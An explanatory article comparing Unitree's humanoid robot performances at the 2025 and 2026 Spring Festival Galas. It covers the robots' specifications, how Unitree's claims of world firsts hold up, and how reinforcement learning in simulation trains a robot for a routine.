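# From the 2025 yangko dance to the 2026 kung fu routine: what a year of progress by Unitree's gala robots shows

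## The two performances and the robots that gave them

The Spring Festival Gala is a variety show that China's state broadcaster, China Media Group, airs live every Lunar New Year's Eve. It has aired since 1983, lasts about four and a half hours, and mixes songs, dances and comedy sketches with official messages. Humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed alongside people in the 2025 and 2026 shows. Humanoid robots have two legs, two arms and a torso, and all of these balanced on their own feet. On 28 January 2025, sixteen of them danced the yangko, a folk dance, and changed places at a slow walk. On 16 February 2026, two dozen smaller ones performed kung fu with backflips and weapons, and changed formation at a run. Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves during Lunar New Year* (2026) described the second performance as a marked improvement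 on the first, in which the robots had looked "stiff and clumsy".

China Daily's *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026) put the 2026 audience at 677 million people across all platforms by midnight. CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's international channel, reported that the live programme drew 79.29 percent of the national television audience. Figures of 13.5 billion and 23 billion also circulate, but they are counts of views rather than people.

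The gala is also a showcase for Chinese industry. Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) traces the country's economic shifts through the programme's advertising, from bicycles and liquor to home appliances and internet services, and places robots next. The gala had a direct effect on Unitree's sales. Cheng's *After this year's gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?* reports an interview with the company's founder, Wang Xingxing, on the night of the 2026 show. Wang said that orders rose sharply as attention to the company grew in 2025, straining production, and that Unitree had built up stock in advance this time. Both the company and the broadcaster therefore had good reasons to make the robots look as capable as possible, and most of the detailed information about the two acts comes from one or the other.

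Wang founded Unitree in 2016 in Hangzhou, in eastern China. The company started with four-legged robots, the kind people call robot dogs, and brought out its first, the Laikago, in 2017, as Yang (2025), in *Chinese robotics giant vows to make robots dependable household assistants*, recounts. Its first full-sized humanoid, the H1, followed in August 2023, and the smaller and much cheaper G1 in May 2024. According to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026), Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, the most of any company in the world, and in August 2026 it became the first humanoid maker to list its shares on the mainland Chinese market. (The ranking isn't settled. In its February report on the gala, Xinhua had put a rival, AgiBot, in first place with just over 5,100.)

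Unitree first performed at the gala before it had any humanoid robots. On 11 February 2021, at the start of the Year of the Ox, 24 of its four-legged A1 robots danced in ox costumes beside the Hong Kong singer and actor Andy Lau. Unitree still advertises the appearance on its website. The yangko dance was therefore the company's second gala act, and the kung fu routine was its third.

### YangBOT, January 2025

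The 2025 act was called *YangBOT*, from "yangko" and "robot". The film director Zhang Yimou staged it with Unitree and the Xinjiang Arts Institute (TechNode, 2025). Yangko is a dance from north-east China. People perform it at festivals in bright costumes, holding handkerchiefs or fans.

Sixteen H1 robots performed the 2025 yangko dance alongside sixteen human dancers, according to *Behind China's humanoid robot dance* (Zhao, 2025). TechNode gives the number of robots only as "more than a dozen". The robots wore floral padded jackets in the north-eastern style and carried red handkerchiefs. Motors at the ends of their arms spun the handkerchiefs, threw them out and drew them back. Fox News' *Humanoid robots bust dance moves alongside humans* describes the routine as preset, with movements that Unitree took from data on real dancers.

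The legwork in the 2025 act was modest. CGTN (2026) describes the performance as handkerchief twirling and simple formation changes, and the robots made those changes at a slow walk. Wang later told Cheng that the pacing hadn't looked good on stage.

The act was not easy. Zhao noted the day after the broadcast that humanoids still struggled to stand upright without wobbling, and mentioned the shaky steps of Tesla's Optimus robot. The H1s also had to cross gaps in the stage floor without tripping. Unitree rehearsed the robots for three months. The performance spread quickly on Chinese social media, though the praise has since cooled. Even Xinhua, the state news agency, later called the 2025 dance routines "somewhat stiff".

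### WuBOT, February 2026

Wang wanted something harder for the next gala and told Cheng, "We couldn't just dance again this year because we danced last year." Unitree and the gala's directors went through martial arts techniques from around the world, had the robots learn them, and kept a few dozen for the show. They called the routine *WuBOT*, after *wushu*, the Chinese word for martial arts.

This time the robots were 24 G1s, about 1.3 metres tall compared with the H1's 1.8, and they performed with children from the Tagou Martial Arts School in Henan province. Chi Yuhan, who directed the gala's technical arts team, said in Deep News' *Innovations Behind the Spring Festival Gala's Robot Performers Unveiled by Founder* (2026) that the stage represented a martial arts school of the future, where robots and children train together. An eleven-year-old performer compared sparring with a robot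 to training with an older pupil. Performing beside children also kept the robots from looking small, as Xiong points out in *The Kung Fu of Machines*, a translated and annotated viewer's commentary.

The act opened with a backflip by a whole group of robots at once, on a glass floor so slippery that Unitree had fitted them with non-slip shoes. The acrobatics that followed went well beyond an ordinary backflip (they appear here by kind, not by running order):

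- Robots vaulted over tables, one after another, in the manner of parkour, the sport of running and climbing over obstacles.
- Launchers built for the show threw robots high into the air, where they turned forward and sideways somersaults before landing.
- A robot did three backflips in a row from one leg.
- A robot took two steps up a wall and flipped backwards off it.
- A robot spun seven and a half turns in an Airflare, a breakdancing move in which the dancer whirls round on the hands with the legs in the air. This is probably what Xiong describes as a pommel horse routine, and calls the most dazzling part of the performance.

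Between these numbers the robots ran to new positions, at up to four metres per second by Unitree's figure.

G1s also sparred with the children using staffs and handled nunchucks, two short sticks joined by a link. Later in the act, the robots performed drunken boxing, a style of kung fu that imitates a drunkard's stagger. In a fall scripted by the directors, one robot dropped to the floor as if it had passed out and then sprang back to its feet.

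For the ending, Unitree used a different robot, the larger H2, to play a "Sword Grandmaster". It performed a slower sword routine, took a young performer's hands, and joined the child in the fist-and-palm salute of Chinese martial arts. Another H2 appeared in the gala that night, though not as part of *WuBOT*. In Yiwu, a city far from the main stage, it wore the armour of the Monkey King, a hero of Chinese legend, and rode on a "cloud" of four-legged robots.

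Robots from other companies also appeared that evening. MagicLab's humanoids were in the opening act and performed a spinning move of their own, the "Thomas 360". Noetix's robots acted in a comedy sketch, and a robot from Galbot folded clothes and cracked walnuts.

### The two acts side by side

| | *YangBOT* | *WuBOT* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 January 2025 | 16 February 2026 |
| Robot model | H1 | G1, with an H2 at the close |
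| Number of robots | 16 | 24 G1s |
| Human partners | 16 dancers | Pupils of the Tagou Martial Arts School |
| Moves | Yangko dancing; spinning, throwing and retrieving handkerchiefs | Group backflip, table vaults, launched somersaults, three single-leg backflips in a row, two-step wall backflip, Airflare of 7.5 turns, weapon routines, drunken boxing |
| Changing formation | Slow walk | Run, at up to 4 metres per second (Unitree's figure) |
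| Props | Handkerchiefs | Staffs, nunchucks, sword; tables, a wall and launchers |
| Preparation | Three months of rehearsal | From November 2025, so roughly three months |

The last row of the table shows that Unitree spent about as long preparing the dance as the kung fu, so a longer rehearsal period can't explain the difference between the two performances. The two figures may not cover the same work, though. Zhao's three months refer to rehearsal, while Wang's period, which starts in November, includes the choice of moves, the storyline and the fine adjustments. Neither figure includes the year of work on motors and software between the two shows.

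Accounts of the number of robots in 2026 differ mainly in precision. Wang told Cheng there were exactly 24 G1s, Deep News reported "over twenty", and Unitree's publicity describes a control system for "dozens of robots". Higher numbers probably come from other footage. VnExpress' *50 China's humanoid robots perform synchronized kung fu* (2026) describes a later Unitree film shot at a historic temple with 50 robots, and another, released after the gala, with more than 40.

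The height of the launched somersault is less clear. Wang spoke of leaps of two to three metres, Unitree's press release gives a maximum "exceeding 3 meters", and Live Science reports a height approaching three metres. CGTN prints both Wang's range and the company's higher figure in the same article without explaining the difference. The figures may differ partly because nobody specifies which part of the robot they refer to. On a machine 1.3 metres tall, the highest point of a foot or a head in mid-somersault can easily be half a metre above the hips. The evidence supports only a height of about three metres, with the help of a launcher.

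### Unitree's list of world firsts

The day after the 2026 gala the company put out a press release, Unitree's *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), in which it claimed the following as things no humanoid robot had done before:

- continuous freestyle table-vaulting parkour
- a launched aerial flip, with a maximum height above three metres
- continuous single-leg flips
- a two-step wall-assisted backflip
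- an Airflare "grand spin" of seven and a half rotations
- high-speed movement of a whole group of robots, at up to four metres per second in any direction
- a fully autonomous martial arts performance by a group of humanoids "with quick cluster movement".

These are Unitree's own claims. Xinhua attributed the ones it repeated to the company. Live Science did the same with the acrobatic firsts, but called the show the world's first fully autonomous martial arts performance without attribution. CGTN stated the acrobatic firsts as fact, but its report adds little support. CGTN belongs to the broadcaster that staged the show, and its sentences on how the robots kept their positions match the press release almost word for word.

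The broadcast shows a robot taking two steps up a wall and flipping off it, and there is no reason to doubt that it happened. Viewers have to trust the release's claim that no other laboratory had managed this earlier, because it offers no evidence. They also have to trust the speed and height figures, because no measurement method was published.

The claims are also narrower than they first appear. Unitree claims firsts for a flip from one leg, repeated flips, and a flip off a wall after two steps. The last item on the list includes a restriction in brackets. Unitree couldn't claim the first backflip by a humanoid, because Yang had already listed backflips among the H1's abilities three weeks after the yangko. The feats are no less impressive to watch, but "seven world firsts" is a poor measure of a year's progress, because a company can always produce another first by describing the trick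 more exactly.

### How a humanoid robot moves and stays upright

A humanoid's rigid parts are connected by joints, and each powered joint has an actuator, which consists of a motor, gears that reduce the motor's speed to increase its force, and the electronics that drive it. The basic G1 has 23 powered joints. Unitree lists six in each leg, five in each arm and one at the waist. Customers can pay for a fuller version with up to two more at the waist, two in each wrist and seven in each three-fingered hand, for a total of 43. The robots at the 2026 gala had newly developed hands, so they may have had a different number of joints.

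An actuator produces torque, or turning force, which engineers measure in newton-metres. A joint needs about 120 newton-metres to hold up a light, horizontal bar one metre long with a twelve-kilogram weight on the far end. Unitree lists a maximum knee torque of 120 newton-metres for the more fully equipped G1 and 90 for the basic version.

Standing on one bent leg uses much of that torque, even though the robot weighs only 35 kilograms. Suppose the knee is 20 centimetres in front of the line through which the body's weight acts. The weight is about 340 newtons, so the knee must supply nearly 70 newton-metres just to stop the robot from sinking. Only the rest is available for pushing off into a jump or absorbing a landing, which is one reason a flip from a single leg needs so much more from the hardware than a dance step does. The torque figures come from Unitree's 2024 catalogue. The machines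 on stage in 2026 were probably stronger, since Live Science reported that the company's engineers had upgraded the motors for the show.

To stay on its feet, a robot needs both strength and measurements of what its own body is doing. Encoders in the joints measure how far each joint has turned, and motion sensors in the body measure tilt, rotation and acceleration. This sensing of one's own body is called proprioception, and it is how people can touch their nose with their eyes closed. Proprioception gives no information about the wall, the table or the child with the staff. To sense its surroundings, the G1 has a depth camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to nearby surfaces with laser light.

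The policy, a trained neural network that runs in a loop, connects the sensors to the actuators. It takes in the latest proprioceptive readings and the movement that the routine requires at that moment, then computes a command for every joint, typically an angle that the joint should move towards. The electronics in each actuator then apply torque according to how far the joint is from that angle, much as a spring pulls harder the further it stretches. The body moves, the sensors take new readings, and the loop starts over.

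This happens many times a second, fast enough for the robot to correct a tilt of a degree or two before it falls. Public descriptions of Unitree's robots are vague about the exact rate. In Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026), Zhou Di, a senior engineer at China's Ministry of Science and Technology, speaks of "millisecond-level" balance control, but he is describing a newer robot that Unitree unveiled in August 2026, not the ones in either gala.

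The feedback loop separates these robots from a music box or a theme-park figure bolted to the floor. The bolted figure can replay a recording of joint angles forever because its movements can't topple it. A two-legged robot that replayed the same recording without using its sensors would soon fall, since no two landings are quite alike. The floor may give a little more, the battery may be a little weaker, or a shoe may slip by a centimetre.

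In the opening of *WuBOT*, for example, Xiong noticed that the robots left the floor together, but some were already standing while others were still in the air. By the next move they were in unison again. A shared timetable is enough to explain the unison, but each robot needed to make its own corrections, using its own sensors, to regain its balance in time after landing early, late or slightly crooked.

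## Whether the two shows can be compared

*YangBOT* and *WuBOT* featured different robots. H1s danced the yangko in *YangBOT*, while nearly all the performers in *WuBOT* were G1s, a smaller model that Unitree had launched eight months before that dance. The directors also asked the two groups to do very different things. Anyone who wants to credit the improvement to a year of progress first has to work out how much of it comes from the machine and how much from the choreography.

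### The H1, the G1 and the H2

Unitree lists the H1 at about 1.8 metres tall and 47 kilograms, with five powered joints in each leg and four in each arm. Each ankle has only one powered joint, so the foot can tilt up and down but not sideways. The standard arm has no powered wrist.

The G1 stands 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, according to Unitree, and has one more joint than the H1 in each leg and each arm. Zhao gave the G1's height as 1.27 metres, which slightly changes some of the results below. The G1 is also far cheaper, starting at 99,000 yuan compared with around 650,000 yuan (about 90,000 dollars) for an H1, according to Zhao.

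The H2, which closed the 2026 act, is the newest of the three. Unitree unveiled it in October 2025, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Launches Next-Generation Bionic Humanoid Robot* (2025). Unitree lists it at 1.82 metres and about 70 kilograms, with 31 joints, including seven in each arm and three at the waist. In its share-listing prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), Unitree counts 25 robots in *WuBOT*, which is consistent with 24 G1s and one H2.

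| | H1 | G1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2023 | May 2024 | October 2025 |
| Height | 1.80 m | 1.32 m | 1.82 m |
| Weight | 47 kg | 35 kg | 70 kg |
| Joints per leg | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Joints per arm | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Maximum leg torque | 360 N·m | 90 or 120 N·m | 360 N·m |
| Time for a 1° lean to reach 10° (calculated) | 1.05 s | 0.90 s | 1.05 s |
| Resistance to rotation, G1 = 1 (calculated) | 2.5 | 1 | 3.8 |
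| Energy of a fall from standing (calculated) | 415 J | 227 J | 625 J |

### What the difference in size does

The calculated rows treat each robot as a rigid pole with evenly spread weight, which puts its centre of mass at half its height. Real robots bend and their weight is uneven, so the absolute numbers are rough. The ratios are more reliable, as long as the robots have roughly the same shape.

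Being bigger makes only one thing easier for a robot, which is that it topples more slowly. A broom is easier to balance on a palm than a pencil for the same reason. The time a pole takes to topple grows with the square root of its height, so the 1.80-metre H1 takes about 1.2 times as long to topple as the 1.32-metre G1. If neither robot corrected itself, a lean of one degree would grow to ten degrees in about 1.05 seconds for the H1 and 0.90 seconds for the G1. The H1s that danced in 2025 therefore had slightly more time to catch themselves than the G1s that performed kung fu in 2026.

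Flipping is easier for the smaller robot. A body's resistance to being spun, or moment of inertia, grows with its mass times the square of its height. That gives 47 × 1.80² = 152 for the H1 and 35 × 1.32² = 61 for the G1, a ratio of 2.5 (2.7 with Zhao's height for the G1). Being taller doesn't give the H1 more time in the air, because any body whose centre of mass rises 40 centimetres and comes down to the same level is airborne for about 0.57 seconds. To complete a turn in that time, the H1 has to leave the floor with two and a half times as much angular momentum as the G1.

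Falls are also less of a problem for the smaller robot. A robot that drops from standing releases energy equal to its weight times the height of its centre of mass. For the H1 that is 47 × 9.81 × 0.90, or about 415 joules, roughly the energy of a ten-kilogram weight falling just over four metres. For the G1 it is about 227 joules (218 with Zhao's height). Both figures are slightly too high, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still some ten centimetres up. Engineers trying difficult moves on real hardware have to accept some falls. When a G1 falls, it suffers less damage and is less dangerous to a child standing nearby, and it costs less than a sixth as much as an H1.

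The H1 could flip too, and had already done a backflip. Its maximum knee torque is three to four times that of the catalogue G1, which more than offsets its 2.5 times greater resistance to rotation. This comparison is crude, because a jump also depends on how much torque a motor can deliver while the joint is moving fast, and Unitree doesn't publish that. But nothing in the catalogue suggests that the H1 was too weak for acrobatics.

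### What Unitree's robots could do, and when

The following dates come from the prospectus and from press reports, most of which describe videos that Unitree released itself.

- 20 March 2024: Unitree posted a video of an H1 doing a backflip from standing. The South China Morning Post called it a first for a full-sized electric robot and noted that the H1 needed a quick adjustment after landing. ("Electric" matters here, because Boston Dynamics' hydraulic Atlas had done backflips years earlier.)
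- 13 May 2024: Unitree launched the G1 and gave its trotting speed as more than two metres per second, according to Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot*.
- 28 January 2025: the H1s danced the yangko.
- February 2025: Unitree showed a G1 doing kung fu. Davis (2025), in *Unitree Releases Kung-Fu Robots on the World*, was writing about the video by 26 February, four weeks after the gala.
- March 2025: a G1 did a side flip, which Lyu (2025), in *Unitree makes history again*, reported on the 20th. On the 21st, Unitree released a video of a G1 springing from its back to its feet, a move called a kip-up, and recovering after a kick from behind, as described in VnExpress' *China's Unitree G1 becomes world's first humanoid robot to perform kip-up*.
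- May 2025: G1s boxed each other in a televised robot fighting contest. Unitree notes that no other model took part.
- 22 September 2025: Unitree announced an "Anti-Gravity" mode for the G1. In the accompanying video, which Robotic Gizmos describes, several people kick and push a G1. Unitree wrote that the robot could quickly get back up even if it fell.
- October 2025: Unitree launched the H2 with a video of ballet-like spins and kickboxing, according to eWeek's *Unitree H2*.
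- December 2025: six G1s danced at a concert by the singer Wang Leehom in Chengdu and did Webster flips, forward somersaults that take off from one leg.
- 16 February 2026: *WuBOT*.

The dates agree wherever more than one source gives them. The videos are weaker evidence of what the robots could do reliably. heise online's *Everybody was Kung Fu Fighting* warns that robotics companies usually publish only what worked. Unitree stressed that the kip-up footage ran at normal speed without AI-generated enhancement, which addresses the suspicion of fakery but not how many attempts came before the successful one. The boxing and the concert are better evidence, because an audience saw the failures as well as the successes.

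### Ability and choreography

Unitree had shown a robot doing a backflip ten months before the yangko dance. The 2025 gala performance didn't include one because the dance didn't call for it, so a flip in the 2026 routine doesn't by itself show that the company learned the move in between.

The same goes for the slow walk. Unitree dates the H1's running record of 3.3 metres per second to 2024, so the robots in the 2025 show were physically capable of crossing the stage much faster than they did. Running as a group is harder, since every robot has to reach the right place without hitting anyone. We can't tell from the broadcast whether Unitree hadn't solved that problem by 2025 or preferred not to risk having sixteen 47-kilogram robots run among sixteen human dancers.

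The G1's first kung fu video appeared so soon after the 2025 gala that Unitree was probably training those moves while it rehearsed the dance. The company says in its prospectus that it upgraded the G1's most dynamic moves five times in the first quarter of 2025. Some of what looks like a year's progress was therefore either nearly finished when the first gala aired or finished within weeks of it.

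Other skills do seem to have been new. The side flip, the kip-up and the Webster flip appeared between the two shows. The prospectus gives no date earlier than the 2026 gala for the table vaults, the launched somersault, the repeated single-leg flips, the wall flip, the Airflare or the fast group running.

The backflip was not new in 2026, but this time a whole group of robots did it at once, on live television. Suppose a robot lands a flip 95 times out of 100, which is reliable enough for filming a video. If twenty such robots flip together and their failures are independent, all of them land only about 36 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance that they all land, each robot has to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time. Unitree hasn't published success rates for either year, but a live group flip is much stronger evidence of reliability than a single flip on film.

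The choice of acts also widened the gap. A yangko uses small steps and a lot of hand movement, so it showed little of what the H1 could do. For 2026, Wang looked for something harder. The public expected this too, and China Daily's *Robots take center stage* (2026), published eleven days before the show, predicted that the new act would make a bigger impact than "a few handkerchiefs". The first act was probably well below the robots' limits and the second fairly close to them. If so, the difference between the acts overstates how much the robots improved.

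### Following one model through time

Comparing a single model over time is fairer. Unitree reports that the H1's best running speed rose from 3.3 metres per second in 2024 to more than 5 in 2025. The company's catalogue page lists 3.3 as the robot's speed and more than 5 as its "potential", so Unitree evidently thought the hardware could reach the higher speed. Better control software probably accounts for much of the improvement, although Unitree also revises its machines without changing their names.

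The G1's kung fu is an even closer match to the gala, because the model and the type of movement are the same. Notebookcheck's *It may not be a household robot* compared a later Unitree video, "Kungfu Kid V6.0", with the footage from early 2025 and found smoother movement and noticeably better spin kicks. heise online described a later G1 video in which the robot barely wobbled during fast kicks, aerial spins and backflips. Both outlets were judging selected clips, but Unitree presumably chose the earlier ones just as carefully. The side flip is further evidence of progress without a new body, since Live Science's *Watch this humanoid robot perform a side flip for the first time* credits it to a software update.

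Lei Yonglin, a customer who started renting out robots in Changsha in February 2025, also saw a change. He told China Daily that one of his machines "could barely walk when I first bought it", could run six months later, and could perform more than a dozen routines by early 2026. He attributed this to software updates, without costly new hardware. Lei has a business to promote, and the article doesn't specify which model he meant (his suppliers include Unitree and a rival, EngineAI). He bought his first robots in the same month that Unitree was showing kung fu online, so if this one was a G1, it came with software far behind what the company could show in a video.

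Software only partly explains the performance of the G1s on the gala stage, because they weren't ordinary G1s. Their top speed of four metres per second is about twice the trotting speed Unitree gave at the model's launch.

### Preparation, special equipment and the stage

Unitree spent about three months preparing for each show and fitted the robots with special equipment both times. In 2025 this was a motorised handkerchief device, so the robots didn't have to watch a loose handkerchief and catch it with their fingers.

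The robots were modified more extensively in 2026. Besides the non-slip shoes, new hands and upgraded motors, the G1s had tougher limbs, Live Science reported. Unitree says in its prospectus that it also developed a system to manage the sudden surges of current that violent movements draw from the battery. A standard G1 might not have completed the routine even with the same software. The calculations above use catalogue weights because Unitree hasn't said what the modified robots weighed.

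Both groups performed on a stage they had rehearsed for, with a fixed running order and human partners who knew their parts. That makes the two shows easier to compare, but it limits what either can show about a robot in an unfamiliar place. Both shows also had automatic formation changes. According to the prospectus, the H1s already moved to new positions without manual control in 2025. The difference was the pace, which The Asia Business Daily's *From Drunken Boxing to Vaulting* also noted.

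### The H2's sword routine

The H2 can be compared with the H1 because they are nearly the same height. The H2 topples at about the same rate, but it has about 1.5 times the weight and resistance to rotation, and it would release about 625 joules in a fall. Both have a maximum leg torque of 360 newton-metres, so the H2 has about a third less torque per kilogram. On those figures, the H2 is harder to throw into a somersault than the H1.

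It didn't attempt one on stage. Its sword routine, which Unitree described as "marked by controlled strength and rhythm", required finer control of the arms and torso than the H1s' dance, as well as safe contact with a child. But the difference between the two large robots' performances is much smaller than the difference between the dancing H1s and the somersaulting G1s. Part of the difference between the large robots is also mechanical. An arm with seven joints can follow a swordsman's movements more closely than an arm with four, and a waist that bends in three directions makes any robot look less stiff. Some of the awkwardness that viewers saw in 2025 came from a lack of joints, so training could not have removed it.

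The H2's launch video had already shown faster spins and kicks than the sword routine, so the routine wasn't the robot's limit. Large robots can also move explosively. In August 2026, Unitree released a video of a new robot nicknamed "Superman", whose legs are 85 centimetres long, compared with 80 for the H1. Yicai reported that it could jump two metres high from standing and run at 12.66 metres per second. Unitree had spent more than three months developing it, so its performance is poor evidence of what an H2 could have done in February.

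## How a robot learns a set routine

Part of the improvement between the two galas came from software. A robot learns a move like a kick mostly by practicing in simulation. Engineers record a person doing the move, fit the recording to the robot's body, and have a simulated robot attempt it repeatedly, scoring each attempt on how closely it matches. Then they load the resulting policy onto the real robot. Unitree hasn't published its procedure for either gala, but other researchers have published theirs in detail. Much of the recent work uses the G1, the model that performed the kung fu, so their papers are the best available guide to how such a robot learns a routine.

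### From a recording to a reference motion

A motion-capture system records the positions of a performer's limbs many times a second. Laboratories often start from large existing collections of these recordings, which cover walking, dancing, sports and much else.

Engineers have to adapt a recording of human movement to the robot, because the G1 is much shorter than an adult, its limbs have different proportions, and it has far fewer joints. This step is called retargeting. *UniTracker* (Yin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does it in two stages. The first uses 16 body parts that a person and a G1 have in common, and reshapes a digital human until those parts line up with the robot's as closely as possible in a neutral pose. The second goes through the recording and adjusts the robot's position, orientation and joint angles so that its 16 parts follow the reshaped human's, while keeping the motion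 smooth.

The result is a reference motion, a table of where every joint and body part should be at each instant. It already lacks some of the original movement. An H1 can't bend its wrist, for example, so a yangko dancer's wrist movements are left out.

The robot may also be unable to perform a reference motion. Robotics 24/7's *Unitree Robotics teaches humanoids to dance with motion capture data* (2025) reports that Unitree's own retargeting accounts for joint positions and speeds, but not for forces or what the motors can deliver. A retargeted jump may look perfect on screen but need twice the torque the knee motors can produce. Training has to find a movement that is close to the reference and physically possible for the robot.

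### The tracking reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a numerical reward for doing well. The policy starts out with random settings, so the simulated robot falls over almost at once. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the better-rewarded actions more likely. For motion tracking, which means following a reference motion closely while staying balanced, the reward can be quite short. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, use one that amounts to this:

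reward = position match + rotation match + velocity match + spin match − penalties

Each match has the same form:

match = exp(−e / σ²)

Here e is the squared error, averaged over the tracked body parts, and σ is a tolerance the researchers choose. A perfect match scores 1, and a very poor one scores close to 0.

In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) set the position tolerance at 30 centimetres. If every tracked part is 5 centimetres out of place, the position match is 0.97. At 15 centimetres it is 0.78, at 30 it is 0.37, and at 60 it is 0.02. Small errors lower the match only slightly, so the robot has some freedom to keep its balance. But if it stands still when the reference motion includes a kick, it loses most of the points for its leg.

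The four matches cover different ways of getting a movement wrong:

- Position compares where the hands, feet, torso and other tracked parts are with where the reference puts them.
- Rotation compares which way they face. A foot can be at the right height with the sole pointing the wrong way.
- Velocity compares how fast they travel, and in what direction. A foot that passes through the right point too slowly will be late for the next one.
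- Spin compares how fast they turn, which matters most in somersaults and spinning kicks.

Liao and colleagues subtract only three penalties: one when a joint nears the end of its range, one when successive commands differ sharply (to discourage trembling), and one when parts of the robot hit each other. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also penalise feet that slip or stamp.

The formula has no term for staying upright because a robot that falls already loses the chance to earn more points. Liao and colleagues end an attempt as soon as the torso's height or tilt, or the height of a hand or foot, strays too far from the reference. Each of the four matches is worth up to 1 point per command, so at 50 commands a second, perfect tracking earns 200 points a second. A robot that falls half a second into a three-second kick combination misses up to 500 points from the remaining two and a half seconds.

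Before scoring the limbs, Liao and colleagues shift the reference motion to where the robot is standing. Otherwise a robot that had slid 20 centimetres sideways would lose points for every limb, however good its form. But this means the limb scores don't measure whether the robot is in the right place, so it can perform beautifully in the wrong part of the stage unless something else corrects its position.

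### Practice in simulation

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained a policy on 8,192 simulated G1s at once. Each training round used 24 control steps from every robot, and 20,000 rounds brought the total to about 3.9 billion steps. At 50 steps a second, that is roughly two and a half years of movement. The training took about 25 hours on a single high-end gaming graphics card.

Researchers start the simulated robot's attempts at random points in the reference motion, with the matching pose and speed, so it can learn to land a jump before it has learned to take off. Liao and colleagues also focus practice on the hard parts. They divide the motion into one-second pieces, count how often attempts fail in each, and start more attempts in and just before the pieces with many failures, because the mistake that causes a fall usually happens slightly earlier. They still start some attempts everywhere else,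 because the policy could otherwise get worse at the easy parts.

A policy that has practised in only one simulated world tends to exploit its quirks and then fail on a real floor. Researchers therefore change the world between attempts, which they call domain randomization. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniXtreme*, give their ranges for the G1:

- Friction between foot and floor varies from 0.3, which is slippery, to 1.6, which is very grippy.
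- The torso's centre of mass moves by up to 2.5 centimetres forwards or backwards and 5 centimetres in other directions.
- Commands reach the motors up to 15 milliseconds late.
- Every one to three seconds a push changes the robot's speed by up to half a metre per second in each horizontal direction. For a 35-kilogram robot, that is like a shove with half its own weight for a tenth of a second.
- The joint and tilt sensors give slightly wrong readings.

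Yin and colleagues also vary the mass of the limbs. The same policy has to cope with all these variations, so it can't rely on any exact value. Training can cover a range of floors, but the non-slip shoes in *WuBOT* still make sense, because the robot's task is much easier when its grip on slippery glass is closer to the middle of that range.

Training a policy on too wide a range of pushes and floors can make the robot move cautiously in all conditions. *OmniXtreme* keeps the ranges moderate while the robot learns the movements, then widens some of them by up to half in a later stage.

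The robot also has to train with its props, since a staff pulls on the arm and changes the robot's balance. A technician at Unitree told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that the team built physical models of the weapons and used them in large-scale reinforcement learning in simulation. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tested a simpler version of this training. They trained two policies that were identical except that one was trained with random forces of up to 20 newtons on the hands, and then hung weights from a real G1's hand. With four kilograms, the elbow moved 15.5 degrees out of place under the ordinary policy and 6.6 degrees under the one trained with random forces. With the latter policy, the robot also held six kilograms.

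### One kick, thirty commands

Take a front kick that lasts 0.6 seconds. At 50 commands a second, the policy issues 30 commands for it, one every 20 milliseconds. (Fifty is the rate that several research teams use on the G1. Unitree hasn't given the rate for the gala.)

At each step the policy receives the latest proprioceptive readings, its own previous command and the reference for that instant, which here includes a knee that should be swinging open. It computes a number for each joint. In Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's version, that number is a correction to the reference angle, and the motor turns the corrected target into torque:

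torque = stiffness × (target − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

Suppose that halfway through the kick the knee is 20 degrees behind the reference and straightening at 4 radians (about 230 degrees) per second. The policy outputs a 1 for this joint, which puts the target 20 degrees ahead of the reference and so 40 degrees, or 0.70 radians, ahead of the knee. With the paper's stiffness of 99.1 and damping of 6.31, the motor applies a torque of 99.1 × 0.70 − 6.31 × 4, or about 44 newton-metres. The policy chooses the target to produce the right torque, and the knee isn't meant to reach it.

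By the next command, the knee has opened by nearly five degrees and the reference has moved on by one step. Suppose the standing foot then slips by a centimetre and the body starts to tip backwards. The next readings show a different tilt and turning speed, so the policy changes its corrections for the standing ankle and hip, and it may also reduce the kick a little. It learned to do this in training, without anyone writing a rule for this slip. The simulated robots slipped on thousands of slightly different floors, and training kept the settings that helped them recover. The robot also has time to respond. By the rough calculation for a G1 without any correction, a lean of one degree takes 0.9 seconds to reach ten degrees, which is enough time for 45 commands.

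In simulation, the policy also receives a reward at each of the 30 steps. The real robot runs the policy without rewards and usually without further learning.

### Moving the policy to the real robot

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman transferred their policy from simulation to a G1 with no extra training on the hardware. The robot danced, crouched and kept its balance while they pushed and dragged it. It could also squat on a soft mattress, though the policy had not been trained on one. They judged that walking steadily on the mattress would need dedicated training.

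The difference that remains between simulation and reality is known as the sim-to-real gap. For *SONIC* (2025), a project at the chip company NVIDIA, Luo, Yuan and colleagues ran the same 124 motions on a simulated and a real G1. The average error in the upper body was 21.8 millimetres in simulation and 22.2 on the robot, but in the feet it rose from 29.0 to 53.7. Simulators reproduce a swinging arm much better than a foot hitting the floor, so the gap is widest in moves that depend on take-offs and landings. Wang Xingxing said after the 2026 gala that his team had followed simulation with fine-tuning on real robots, according to Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026).

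Geopolitechs argues that robots on a stage "simply execute a predetermined trajectory". That is a fair description of the reference motion, but the policy and the motors continually determine the torques during the performance.

### What Unitree has disclosed, and what it hasn't

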